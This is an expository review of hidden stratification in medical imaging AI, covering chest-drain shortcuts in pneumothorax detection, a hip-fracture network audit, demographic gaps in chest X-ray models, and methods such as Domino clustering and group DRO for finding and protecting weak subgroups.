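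Seah and colleagues attribute the software's consistency to its many labels. They point out that body position was the only subgroup not among the 124 findings, and that it had the largest drop in AUC. They call this circumstantial evidence, since a pneumothorax is harder to see in a patient who is lying down, whatever labels the developers use. Labeling drains does not by itself stop a network from using a drain as a clue to pneumothorax, because the clue still reduces the network's training error on the pneumothorax label. More accurate pneumothorax labels, or more untreated cases in the training data, might have made the software just as consistent. Testing whether the extra labels made the difference would require training the same network on the same images with and without them, which this study did not do.

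Annalise.ai paid for the research, and nine of the eleven authors worked for the company or were seconded to it. Oakden-Rayner, one of the other two, declared no competing interests. The test images came from the same population as the training images, but no patient was in both. The study is good evidence that a pneumothorax detector can work as well on untreated patients as on treated ones. An outside team would still need to test the software at hospitals that had no part in its training.

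### Catheters, breathing tubes and other chest models

Two years later, researchers at the same company did find a weakness in a newer version of the software. In *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance*, Tang, Seah and colleagues (2023) used the same collection of test images to test how well the software detected catheters, feeding tubes and breathing tubes and judged whether their tips were in the right place. Its AUC was above 0.99 for detecting these devices but between 0.86 and 0.91 for judging their position.

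They calculated the position figures only for patients who had the device. Many X-rays show no tube, and it is easy to see that a missing tube is not in the wrong place. Including these X-rays would have been another way for easy cases to raise the average, making the software look better.

Of the central catheters, the software was worst at judging the position of those that enter through the arm. These are thinner than the others, and a misplaced one may have its tip near the armpit, far from where most catheter tips appear. Tang and colleagues suspect hidden stratification, even though the software has a long list of labels. The details fit two of the causes proposed in 2020, subtle features and few examples.

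They also suggest that breathing-tube patients with a second device in the gullet could be another hidden subclass. The software failed to flag ten badly placed breathing tubes, and all ten patients had such a device, usually a feeding tube. But patients on a ventilator very often have a feeding tube, so the pattern means little without knowing how many of the correctly flagged patients had one too.

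*CheXbreak* (2021), a study from outside the company, examined which patients chest X-ray models tend to misclassify. For some of the models, the patient's age and the presence of a pneumothorax or support devices, such as tubes and lines, helped predict errors. The researchers then built a second model to predict an X-ray model's errors from its outputs and clinical information about the patient, and the best version had an AUC close to 0.9. This supports the general claim that errors cluster in recognisable kinds of case. It is less specific than the drain experiment, because a link between tubes and errors doesn't show whether the tubes caused false alarms or missed diagnoses.

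Another group of developers has tried to make the shortcut less useful. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* describes a prototype that learns from both the usual yes-or-no label for the whole image and an outline that a person has drawn along the edge of the lung where it has come away from the chest wall. The network has to find that edge to match the outline, and a drain elsewhere in the chest is little help in finding it.

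These networks were all built between 2017 and 2023, so their results don't establish how well a newer imaging model would do on untreated patients. Finding out would require testing it the same way, on X-rays with chest drains labelled.

### The hip-fracture network, audited

The most thorough follow-up was *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (2022), in which Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues compared the hip network with doctors, tested it at a second hospital, and looked for patterns in its errors. Several of them had built the network, so the study was not independent, but they were looking for reasons not to use it.

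Five radiologists and the network read the same 400 X-rays, half of which showed a fracture. The network had an AUC of 0.994 and the radiologists 0.969. Part of this lead came from the scoring, which counted a radiologist's answer as positive only if it was "definitely fracture". When the researchers also counted "likely fracture, needs further imaging", the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985.

The team then repeated the schema completion on these 400 images and found nothing alarming. The network had a lower AUC than the radiologists in only one subgroup, subtle fractures (0.964 against 0.982). This is consistent with the 2020 result, but there were only nine subtle fractures. On cervical fractures, the network and the radiologists performed almost equally well.

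In the error audit, a radiologist reviewed the network's ten mistakes on the 400 images and noticed several hips with abnormal bone, which the list of fracture types had not covered. The team searched all 400 images for such cases and found six hips with either a severely deformed joint or Paget's disease, a disorder in which the body rebuilds bone in a disorganised way. The network was wrong on three of the six, an error rate of 50% compared with 2.5% overall.

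No version of the original schema would have revealed this, because it described the fracture and not the bone around it. The 50% estimate is very rough. It comes from six patients, and the auditor noticed the group because the network had failed on some of its members, which tends to exaggerate the error rate. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues accept that such findings may not be statistically reliable. They argue that an audit is meant to find possible dangers, which someone can then test properly on more patients with Paget's disease.

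The network also missed a fracture whose pieces had moved far apart, which a doctor would consider easy to see. Heat maps, which show the parts of an image that most affected the output, suggested that the network relied most on the inner edge of the bone's neck. Doctors check that edge too, because it normally forms part of a smooth curve. In this patient, the displaced pieces happened to line up in something like an intact curve. That might be why the network missed the fracture, but the team avoided concluding much from a single image.

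The developers had excluded another subclass, hips with metal implants, because a fracture around an implant looks different and is a different kind of injury. These made up more than a quarter of the hips in the Adelaide collection. When the system detects metal, it does not analyse the image. Hospitals then know not to rely on it for those patients, which is safer than an unnoticed weakness, but they still need someone to read those X-rays.

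The most serious failure was on 81 hips from Stanford's medical centre. The network's AUC there was 0.980, close to the Adelaide figure, but its sensitivity dropped from 95.5% to 75%. It missed ten of the 40 fractures, which the team judged would make the system unusable there. In the doctoral thesis *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*, which includes an earlier draft of the audit, Oakden-Rayner (2021) explains that the team had used the development images to set the threshold at 0.62, matching the best doctor's sensitivity. To find 97% of the Stanford fractures, they would have had to lower it to 0.0001, and the network would then have wrongly flagged about one in eight intact hips.

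A different mix of fractures doesn't seem to be the reason, because about 45% were in the neck of the bone at both hospitals and the rest were lower down. According to the thesis, the team had no reasonable explanation, and a network with a stable AUC ought to have fairly stable sensitivity. But one can change without the other, as happened for edema when Chapagai and colleagues tried their chest X-ray network on Stanford patients.

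## How do hidden groups relate to differences by race, sex and age?

A patient's race, sex and age are usually on record, unlike the presence of a chest drain, but a model's poor performance on one of these groups can still go unnoticed if its developers never publish separate results for that group. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which fewer than 4% of the AI devices approved in the United States came with any information on race or ethnicity.

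An unrecorded subclass of disease, such as pneumothorax without a drain, can also produce a gap between recorded patient groups. Suppose a model finds 95% of pneumothoraces with a drain and 70% of those without, whoever the patient is. In group A, 80% of cases have a drain, and in group B, 50% do. The model's sensitivity in each group is then:

Group A: 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.90

Group B: 0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.825

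A developer who had the group records but no drain labels would see a gap of 7.5 percentage points between the groups, and might blame it on a shortage of group B patients in the training data. Comparing patients with the same drain status would show no gap. If half the cases in each group had drains, both groups would score 0.825, and the equal scores would hide the fact that the model misses 30% of untreated patients.

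### Men, women and chest drains

Something similar seems to have happened with real X-rays. Researchers had found that chest X-ray models did better on men for some diseases and on women for others, even after training on equal numbers of men and women. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (*Slicing Through Bias*, 2024) looked for the reason in the NIH collection and in CheXpert, from Stanford Hospital, using drain labels from earlier projects. In the NIH images, 49.5% of men with a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 42.8% of women. In CheXpert, the shares were almost equal among patients with a pneumothorax, but among those without one, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had a drain.

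The networks gave higher scores to X-rays with drains whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax. In CheXpert, that would make men without a pneumothorax harder to tell apart from true cases. The AUCs for men and women differed significantly in that dataset (p < 0.001), but not after the researchers balanced the test set so that drains were equally common in both sexes (p > 0.1).

This is good evidence that drains contributed to the gap. But only 972 CheXpert images had drain labels, so a smaller gap could have gone undetected. The effect in the NIH images is probably modest, since with the AUCs from the original drain experiment, the difference in drains would lower women's AUC by only about 0.01.

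Olesen and colleagues found a likely second shortcut in atelectasis, in which part of a lung deflates. Among images without atelectasis, heart-monitor cables appeared in 95% of a sample from the cluster where the network did worst and 10% of a sample from the cluster where it did best. Among images with atelectasis, the figures were 50% and 99%. The network apparently used the cables as a sign of atelectasis. The researchers suspect that this explains the sex gap for atelectasis too, but they did not repeat the balancing test for cables.

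### Underdiagnosis in chest X-ray models

*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) drew the most attention to these gaps. The researchers trained networks on each of three collections, NIH, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR (which comes from a Boston hospital), and on all three combined, a total of 707,626 images. They concentrated on the label "no finding", which means that none of the listed diseases is present. Their underdiagnosis rate is the share of patients with a labelled disease whom the network classifies as "no finding".

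In the Boston data, this rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than White women. The other two collections had no race or insurance records. In the NIH images, the rates were instead highest among men and patients over 80, but the results for the oldest patients come from very few images.

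The groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued that random errors would have raised both, and that the networks must therefore be selectively underdiagnosing these patients.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that the same pattern can arise when groups differ in age and disease and researchers use one threshold for everyone, as they did here. In CheXpert, 9% of Black women over 40 have the label "no finding", compared with 21% of those under 40. For White women the figures are 7% and 15%. If a network gives one group higher "no finding" scores overall, a shared threshold will label more of that group's members "no finding", both healthy and ill.

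Their other objection was that the test labels shared any bias in the training labels. If doctors miss more disease in one group, a network that repeats the doctors' mistakes will match the test labels and appear fair, while one that finds the missed disease will be marked wrong.

The threshold objection is more damaging because it predicts the pattern that the 2021 study found. The label objection makes any result hard to interpret, but it doesn't easily explain this one. A network that detected disease the doctors had missed would seem to report too much disease in the affected group, whereas these networks seemed to report too little. Bernhardt and colleagues argued only that the experiment could not separate a biased model from biased data, not that the networks were fair.

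Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had anticipated part of this, noting that separate thresholds require knowing each patient's group, are hard to set for small groups, and treat race as if it had sharp boundaries. They also argued that missing more disease in one group harms its members even if the cause is a difference in prevalence. That is true, but the cause still determines what a developer should change. Their results also depend on the measure. Among patients the network classified as healthy, the share who were actually ill tended to be lower among women than men and among younger people than older ones.

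### Recognising race from an X-ray

The networks in the 2021 study received only the image, so any difference in how they treated patients had to come from something in it. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, including Oakden-Rayner, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99 on X-rays and 0.81 on mammograms. Radiologists generally cannot predict race from these images.

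Age, sex, disease and body build did not explain how networks could predict race from medical images. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, diagnoses alone with at most 0.61, and all four factors together with only 0.65. A network usually did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole image.

It is still not fully clear how networks predict race from chest X-rays. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites later work in which technical settings, such as the direction of the X-ray beam through the chest, contributed substantially. Other kinds of image may reveal less about race. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, a study of heart ultrasound, networks predicted age and sex well, but their predictions of race were less accurate, seemed to rely on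 known confounders, and did not transfer well between hospitals.

A network trained only to detect disease can also learn information about race. In *Reading Race* (2021), the preprint of the 2022 study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues kept a disease network's internal features fixed and trained a new final layer to predict race from them. The AUC for Black patients was 0.86. In a similar test, Sutariya and Petersen got an AUC of 0.64 across four racial groups from a network trained with several precautions against bias, such as using only frontal images.

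A network that can tell groups apart can use each group's base rate. Age provides a simple example. Suppose an X-ray has features that are four times as likely in a chest with no finding as in one with disease. With the CheXpert rates for Black women, the probability of "no finding" is:

Under 40: (0.21 × 4) ÷ (0.21 × 4 + 0.79) = 0.52

Over 40: (0.09 × 4) ÷ (0.09 × 4 + 0.91) = 0.28

At a threshold of 0.4, the network flags the older woman but not the younger one, even though the evidence is identical. Both probabilities are correct given the labels, so the network is perfectly calibrated across groups, but it will miss more disease in younger women.

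### Do these cues cause the gaps?

In the largest test so far, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, 2024) trained 3,456 networks on the Boston X-rays, varying the disease, the patient group and the training method. Networks whose features revealed more about a patient's group also tended to have larger gaps between groups in how often they missed disease. The reported correlations range from 0.59, for sex and pneumothorax, to 0.82, for age and "no finding". But the researchers note that a network may contain information about race without using it. A change in training could also affect both the information and the gap.

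Sutariya and Petersen changed the images instead. They either cropped each X-ray to a rectangle around the lungs or blacked out everything except the lungs and a margin around them. These are the results when they trained on the Boston images and tested on Stanford's:

| Images | AUC for race | AUC for disease | Average racial gap in disease AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
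| Cropped | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Blacked out | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |

Blacking out removed the most information about race but did not change the gap. Cropping removed less and narrowed the gap slightly, though on the Boston test images it widened from 0.033 to 0.035. The paper gives no margins of error for the gaps, and blacking out also made diagnosis worse, which could have created new disparities. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with a simple rule that less information about race means a smaller gap.

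Corrections for gaps in error rates between groups work better at the hospital where developers make them than elsewhere. One method that Yang and colleagues tried trains a second network to predict the patient's group from the diagnostic network's features, and trains the diagnostic network to make that prediction less accurate. This and similar methods could close the gaps on Boston test images with little loss of AUC, but for "no finding", networks with smaller gaps had larger differences in calibration between groups.

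The researchers then tested their networks on X-rays from other hospitals. In five of 16 combinations of disease and patient group, the networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more, the correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was only weakly positive. Choosing the network with the least information about patient groups worked better, on average, than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Haoran Zhang, one of the lead authors, advises hospitals to train models on their own data whenever they have enough.

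Vision-language models can also perform unequally across demographic groups, even though they learn from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports and need no disease labels. To diagnose pneumonia, for example, the model compares how well an image matches "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia". Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, compared one such model, CheXzero, with three radiologists on 666 CheXpert images. CheXzero was about as accurate as the radiologists on three findings, but its performance varied more by sex, age and race.

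The evidence for the racial comparison is weak. If the 666 images have the same mix of patients as the rest of CheXpert, only about 36 are of Black patients, and even fewer would show any one disease. The age results are based on more data. Among women in the Boston collection, the underdiagnosis rate was about 20 percentage points higher at ages 18 to 40 than over 80. CheXzero had smaller gaps than a conventional network of similar accuracy on Boston test images, but generally larger gaps on four other collections. Adding the patient's group to the sentence ("The female patient has pneumonia") reduced the gaps for some findings but not for pneumonia.

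### Four explanations for a measured gap

When a model misses more disease in one group, there are four main explanations, and more than one can be true.

| Explanation | How to check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Disease is more common in one group, or takes different forms | Compare patients of similar age with the same kinds of disease and image, or reweight the test set to match | The gap shrinks |
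| The labels are wrong more often in one group | Have several radiologists relabel a sample without knowing the patients' groups | The gap changes under the new labels |
| A shared threshold suits one group better | Plot sensitivity against false alarms for each group | The curves coincide, but the threshold falls at different points on them |
| The model separates cases from non-cases less well in one group | Compare the curves again, with corrected labels and matched patients | One group's curve is still lower |

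Researchers need to check labels and patient mix before judging whether a model discriminates, because both can change its AUC, as chest drains did in CheXpert. According to Sutariya and Petersen, racial gaps in underdiagnosis tended to disappear when later researchers accounted for age, sex and the mix of diseases. This favours patient mix as the explanation for at least some of the 2021 results.

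Bissoto and colleagues trained a network to detect an enlarged heart, and its results seem to differ by race mainly because of the threshold for flagging a patient. The network ranked Black patients about as well as patients overall, with an AUC of 0.86 for both, but it flagged a larger share of them. Its sensitivity was 0.60 for Black patients and 0.47 overall, while its specificity was 0.89 and 0.94. A separate threshold for Black patients could remove most of that difference, but it would not correct wrong labels. Bernhardt and colleagues think relabelling the images may be the only effective remedy for those.

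A threshold cannot explain the racial gaps in AUC that Sutariya and Petersen measured. Chance might explain the gap on their Boston test images, because they selected only 35 positive cases of each disease per racial group.

### Grouping patients by how their images look

Some researchers now leave demographic records out of training. One example is *Fairness Beyond Demographics* by Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Carneiro, who co-wrote the original hidden stratification paper. They group images that a neural network represents similarly into cohorts, then train the model with an extra penalty for poor performance on some cohorts, such as the average error on the worst one. This avoids relying on demographic groups, which become very small when developers combine sex, age and race.

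Researchers trained models using appearance-based cohorts instead of demographic groups, on two collections of skin images and one of mammograms. With the best of the training methods they tried, this change reduced the average AUC gap between demographic groups from 0.082 to 0.067. The AUC of the worst-off group rose from 0.851 to 0.869, and overall AUC rose slightly. With another method, the gap widened from 0.095 to 0.106. The researchers did not test chest X-rays, and they say that the step that sorts images into cohorts still needs to be more stable.

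The cohorts corresponded only weakly to sex, age or skin type. In one skin collection they corresponded more closely to disease, with the share of malignant images ranging from 0% to 66% across cohorts. Masroor and colleagues prove that no demographic group can have a higher average error than the worst cohort, provided that each demographic group consists of whole cohorts. That condition was not met for sex in the skin collection, where every cohort contained both men and women. If women's average error were 0.3 and men's 0.1 in every cohort, with equal numbers of each, every cohort would average 0.2 and comparing cohorts would not reveal the difference. The support for the method therefore comes from its test results, and a developer who uses it still needs demographic records to check whether it has worked.

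*Beyond Metadata* describes a compromise in which software estimates named traits, such as age band, image quality or camera angle, from the image, and the estimates are corrected using a small set of images with recorded traits. On retinal photographs, the resulting groups matched the recorded trait most closely tied to the model's failures 83% of the time, compared with 38% for groups based on appearance alone. On CheXpert, they did no better, at 71% compared with 72% for appearance alone.

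Using these groups in training improved accuracy for the worst group in 14 of 15 comparisons. The exception was the strongest existing method on CheXpert, where accuracy for the worst group fell from 78% to 75% and balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, fell from 90% to 81%. Doctors can understand named traits more easily than numbered cohorts, but someone has to think of the traits in advance, as with schema completion.

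## Can hidden groups be found automatically and protected in training?

A radiologist had to look through the chest X-ray network's mistakes to notice the missing drains. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* also describes an attempt to find hidden groups by computer, using k-means clustering, a standard method of sorting data into groups.

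### Clustering with k-means

A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, and the final layer calculates the answer from that list. The researchers took the features of every test image with a given label, such as pneumothorax, and searched for clusters of similar lists:

1. They chose a number of clusters, k, and k starting points. The program assigned each image to the nearest point, moved each point to the average of its images, and repeated this until the clusters settled.
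2. They did this for k = 2, 3, 4 and 5.
3. For each k, they ignored clusters of 100 images or fewer and picked the two clusters with the biggest difference in error rate.
4. Of the resulting pairs, they kept the one whose centres were furthest apart.

The pneumothorax run included only images labeled as pneumothorax, so every error was a missed pneumothorax. Drains appeared in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error cluster, compared with 80% of pneumothorax images overall. A radiologist comparing the two sets of X-rays would have had a good chance of spotting the difference.

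The method failed on MURA, the collection of limb X-rays. Cases with metalwork made up 29% of the high-error cluster and 26% of the low-error one, while cases with worn joints made up 12% and 8%. A radiologist would learn very little from comparing these clusters, although the network was far worse at detecting worn joints than metalwork. Worn joints made up 43% of the abnormal cases overall, so if all these percentages describe the same images, most of the worn joints were in clusters that the selection rule discarded.

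Sohoni and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect clustering to work at least sometimes. A network's answer depends only on the features, so if treated and untreated pneumothoraces had the same distribution of features, the network would do equally well on both. A gap in performance therefore means the features differ, and a larger gap means the two groups are easier to separate. But the groups may still overlap too much to form distinct clusters.

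Finding the drains was also an easy test, because the researchers already knew to count them. And because a cluster needs at least 100 images, small groups cannot form one, such as the six abnormal hips found in the audit of the hip network.

### Domino

Researchers now call this kind of search subgroup discovery, or slice discovery. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) introduced an influential early method. It uses a separate network to turn each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. That network was trained on pairs of images and texts, so that an X-ray and a sentence describing it get similar embeddings. The method then groups the images by their embeddings, their labels and the tested model's predictions.

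The sorting uses a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several groups, each with its own typical embedding, mix of labels and mix of predictions. For an image with embedding z, label y and prediction ŷ, the probability of belonging to group j is proportional to:

P(j) × P(z | j) × P(y | j)^γ × P(ŷ | j)^γ

The program alternates between estimating which group each image belongs to and updating the description of each group. The number γ controls how much the labels and predictions count. Suppose two groups of pneumothorax X-rays are the same size, and a missed case looks equally typical of both. The model predicted "no pneumothorax" for 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. With γ = 1, the missed case is four times as likely to belong to the first group. With γ = 10, it is about a million (4¹⁰) times as likely.

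To describe a group in words, Domino takes the group's average embedding, subtracts the average for its most common label, and finds the closest match in a list of phrases.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino and earlier methods on 1,235 problems with a planted weakness. They made a subclass rare, gave it wrong labels, or strengthened a spurious correlate, and kept only the trained models that were clearly less accurate on the planted group. Domino found 36% of the groups, while no earlier method found more than 23%. On everyday photographs, its top-ranked phrase for a group was the right name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of tests, depending on the type of weakness. Some of the misses may have been real weaknesses that nobody had planted, so the researchers also ran tests with simulated predictions, in which the planted weakness was probably the only one.

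These tests may also explain why k-means found drains but not worn joints. On chest X-rays, the tested network's own features worked about as well as the separate embeddings when the weakness came from a spurious correlate, but worst when it came from rarity or wrong labels. A network that relies on drains must represent them somehow, but it need not represent a distinction it has failed to learn. Worn joints were often labeled wrongly, so they probably belong with the harder cases.

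In *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation* (2026), Liu, Bhatia and Fetit extended Domino to radiologists' reports and the technical information stored with each X-ray (metadata). They planted three weaknesses in chest X-ray networks and looked at the ten X-rays that the method placed most confidently in its best group. The table gives the average share of these ten that belonged to the planted group.

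| Information used | Spurious correlate | Rare group | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors, no clustering | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Image | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Image and metadata | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Report and metadata | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Metadata | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |

The 0.91 is less impressive than it looks. The rare group was side-view X-rays, which can be identified from the metadata. With wrong labels, only three of the seven combinations Liu and colleagues tried did better than taking all the errors together. The planted group also made up 20% of every main test set, a large share for a hidden subclass. Raising the share to 30% improved every result in the wrong-label test, so the method would probably do worse with a smaller group.

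### Fifteen groups of chest X-rays

Real X-rays come with no list of the correct groups, which makes discovered groups hard to check. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) removed the labels from Domino's formula so that a hospital could sort new patients before they were diagnosed. In a longer follow-up study, Bissoto and colleagues applied this version to 223,228 chest X-rays from CheXpert Plus, a release of the Stanford collection with far more information about each image and patient.

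The researchers trained a network to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, on 80% of the images. They fitted 15 clusters to another 10% and used them to sort the remaining 22,281 images. For comparison, they measured performance in 17 groups defined by recorded attributes, such as sex, race, age band and the direction of the X-ray beam.

| | 15 discovered groups | 17 recorded groups |
|---|---|---|
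| Share with cardiomegaly | 8% to 61% | 10% to 24% |
| Accuracy | 0.61 to 0.92 | 0.80 to 0.95 |
| Sensitivity | 0.10 to 0.98 | 0.39 to 0.60 |
| AUC | 0.67 to 0.89 | 0.82 to 0.91 |

These ranges come from the paper's group-by-group results, which differ slightly from its summaries. The highest accuracy among the discovered groups is 0.90 in the abstract but 0.92 in the text, as it is here. For the recorded groups, the text gives a top accuracy of 0.94 and a top AUC of 0.88.

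The clustering used the network's own predictions, which alone can produce extreme figures. This may explain why the discovered groups seem to reveal much larger failures, especially in sensitivity. If you put every X-ray a network flagged into one group and the rest into another, the first group would have 100% sensitivity and 0% specificity, and the second would have 0% sensitivity and 100% specificity, however good the network was.

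Group A5 is very close to the first case, with a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.02. Because the network flags nearly everyone in A5, its accuracy of 0.61 there is just the share of the group's patients who have cardiomegaly. The overall results imply that roughly 60% of all the patients the network flagged had cardiomegaly. So if a doctor already knew that the network had flagged a new patient, learning that the patient belonged to A5 would add little.

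AUC is a better test because it doesn't depend on a threshold. In the researchers' analysis, A5 was the only group whose AUC differed significantly from that of the other patients. The AUCs of the other discovered groups run from 0.77 to 0.89, a range not much wider than that of the recorded groups.

Even A5's low AUC may come from how the method formed the group. Suppose four patients with cardiomegaly score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, and four without it score 0.75, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05. The AUC is 13/16, or 0.81. Among the four patients who score above 0.5, it falls to 2/3, or 0.67, because selecting by score removes the easiest comparisons. Group A11, whose most distinctive known feature is low scores, has an AUC of 0.79 with a margin of 0.02. That also looks well below the overall 0.86, and the paper does not explain why the difference was not significant in its test.

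The 2025 study has the same problem. The accuracy gap between groups grew as the researchers gave the predictions more weight. They took this as a sign that the method exposed hidden failures, but selecting by score would also widen the gap. The most striking group they found contained 721 benign and 17 malignant skin lesions, and the network was only 5% accurate on it. The network must have called about 95% of the benign lesions malignant, so the group was mostly false alarms. A fairer comparison would be with groups of the same size chosen by score alone.

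There is better evidence that the clusters correspond to real features of the images. In a separate test, Bissoto and colleagues added bright vertical lines and a hospital tag to some X-rays, more often to those with cardiomegaly. Without information about either mark, the method produced separate groups for X-rays with both marks, only the lines, only the tag, and neither. Among the unaltered X-rays, many groups matched the camera view or the presence of medical devices. Others remained unexplained. Groups A4 and A14 both contained many devices, but sensitivity was 0.39 in one and 0.15 in the other.

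Acting on a group's description can be risky too. The network's sensitivity was only 0.10 in group A0, which contained unusually many heavy men, and the researchers suggest sending patients like these to a specialist instead. But sensitivity was 0.47 among all the severely obese patients in the test set, the same as overall, and 0.48 among all the men. Neither weight nor sex alone seems to explain the poor result in A0, and a hospital that sent every heavy man to a specialist might gain very little.

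### Training for the worst group

Once developers have groups, they can try to train a network that does well on all of them. The usual method is group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, which Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, adapted for large neural networks. Ordinary training minimises the average penalty over all cases. Group DRO calculates the average penalty in each group and minimises the largest of these averages:

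minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers and L_g for the average penalty in group g. Suppose 800 pneumothoraces have a drain and 200 do not, and training could produce either of two networks.

| | With a drain | Without a drain | Average of all 1,000 | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| Network 2 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

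Ordinary training would select network 1 because its average penalty is lower (0.26 versus 0.34). Group DRO would select network 2 because its highest group penalty is lower (0.50 versus 0.90). Network 2 lowers the penalty for untreated patients but triples it for treated patients. In practice, the training program adjusts one network instead of choosing between finished ones. It repeatedly gives more weight to whichever group currently has the higher penalty, then adjusts the network.

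Group DRO can fail with a large network because the network can fit every training image almost perfectly, so every group's penalty is close to zero and no group stands out as the worst. Sagawa and colleagues saw this when they trained a network to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs where few of the blond people were men. Ordinary training reached 94.8% accuracy on average but only 41.1% on the worst group, and group DRO did no better on that group. When they also penalised large internal numbers to stop the network fitting the training images so closely, group DRO reached 86.7% on the worst group and 93.5% on average.

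Wrong labels can also lead group DRO to put most of the training weight on a group it can't improve. In the earlier example of look-alike images, 40% have the wrong label, so the best possible output for them, 0.6, still leaves an average penalty of 0.67. If these images form the worst group, reducing any other group's penalty below 0.67 does nothing for the group DRO objective. A network that always answered 0.5 would have a penalty of 0.69, which is only slightly higher.

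### Clustering first, then training

Group DRO requires knowing which group each training image belongs to. Sohoni and colleagues' method, GEORGE, estimates the groups by clustering. It trains an ordinary network, clusters the image features within each label, and trains a new network with group DRO, using the clusters as the groups. Standard clustering often failed to separate small groups, including those the network did worst on. GEORGE therefore splits the images into more clusters than seem necessary and discards the clusters that look spurious.

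On the celebrity photographs, GEORGE raised accuracy on the worst subclass from 40% to 54%. With the true subclass labels, group DRO reached 89%. GEORGE reached 87% when it used features from a network pretrained on a huge collection of other images, so most of the shortfall came from poor clusters. But the pretrained features did worse than GEORGE's usual ones on the other three datasets, and there is no automatic way yet to choose between them.

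GEORGE didn't help on the skin photographs, where brightly coloured patches make many of the benign lesions easy to classify.

| AUC on skin lesions | Overall | Without patch images | Benign cases needing biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.957 | 0.922 | 0.875 |
| GEORGE | 0.927 | 0.912 | 0.876 |
| Group DRO with true subclass labels | 0.933 | 0.923 | 0.875 |

Both forms of group DRO lowered the overall AUC without clearly improving the harder cases. Since even using the true labels made no difference, better clusters would probably not have helped. Group DRO can help when training gives a group too little weight, but the lesions that needed a biopsy were hard for doctors too.

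The clustering was still useful as a warning. In 70% of runs, without using biopsy labels, it separated out a cluster of benign lesions of which at least 77% had needed a biopsy. The AUC on the worst cluster averaged 0.893, much closer to the true AUC for biopsy cases than the overall AUC of 0.957.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Invariant Representation Learning for Addressing Subgroup Underrepresentation* (2023) reports a better result for group DRO on images from the same archive. An ordinary network did badly on malignant lesions photographed with a bandage, and group DRO did better on them. Retraining only the last layer of the network also helped these patients, but a different group then had the worst results.

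### Which groups to protect

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) found in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* that protecting whichever group has the worst results can backfire. They selected CheXpert training images so that pacemakers usually appeared with one answer about fluid around the lung. The pattern held for 95% of patients of one sex and 80% of the other. The test images had no such link, and the network's accuracy fell from 90% to 66%.

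Accuracy also differed between men and women, but group DRO with sex as the group can't work here. However the sexes are weighted, the pacemaker pattern still holds for 80% to 95% of the weighted training data, so the network keeps learning it. Defining groups by both pacemaker and disease allows training to give more weight to the patients who break the pattern.

Alloula and colleagues ran similar experiments on three non-medical datasets, with other attributes in place of sex and pacemakers. Across all four datasets, accuracy on the less accurately classified of the two groups (men or women, in the X-ray experiment) averaged 70.5% with ordinary training. Using those two groups in training lowered it slightly, to 69.4%, while using the groups that captured the spurious correlate raised it to 77.9%. Randomly chosen groups generally lowered it. The researchers deliberately made the correlations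 strong and knew their cause, which developers rarely know. Still, the results are a good reason to find out why a model does badly on a group before using that group in training.

Bissoto and colleagues tried this with group A10, which contained many pacemakers. They trained a new network with group DRO, treating A10 and everyone else as the two groups. On 200 test images with pacemaker annotations, balanced accuracy rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. With so few images, each figure has a margin of error of at least six points. Testing both networks on the same images makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but the 3.2-point gain could still be due to chance.

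A10 was also an odd group to protect. It was chosen because it had the second-lowest accuracy, 0.76. But more of its patients had cardiomegaly, and the network's sensitivity is much lower than its specificity, so accuracy tends to fall as the disease becomes more common. A10's balanced accuracy was about 0.77, compared with 0.70 overall, and its AUC of 0.87 was about average.

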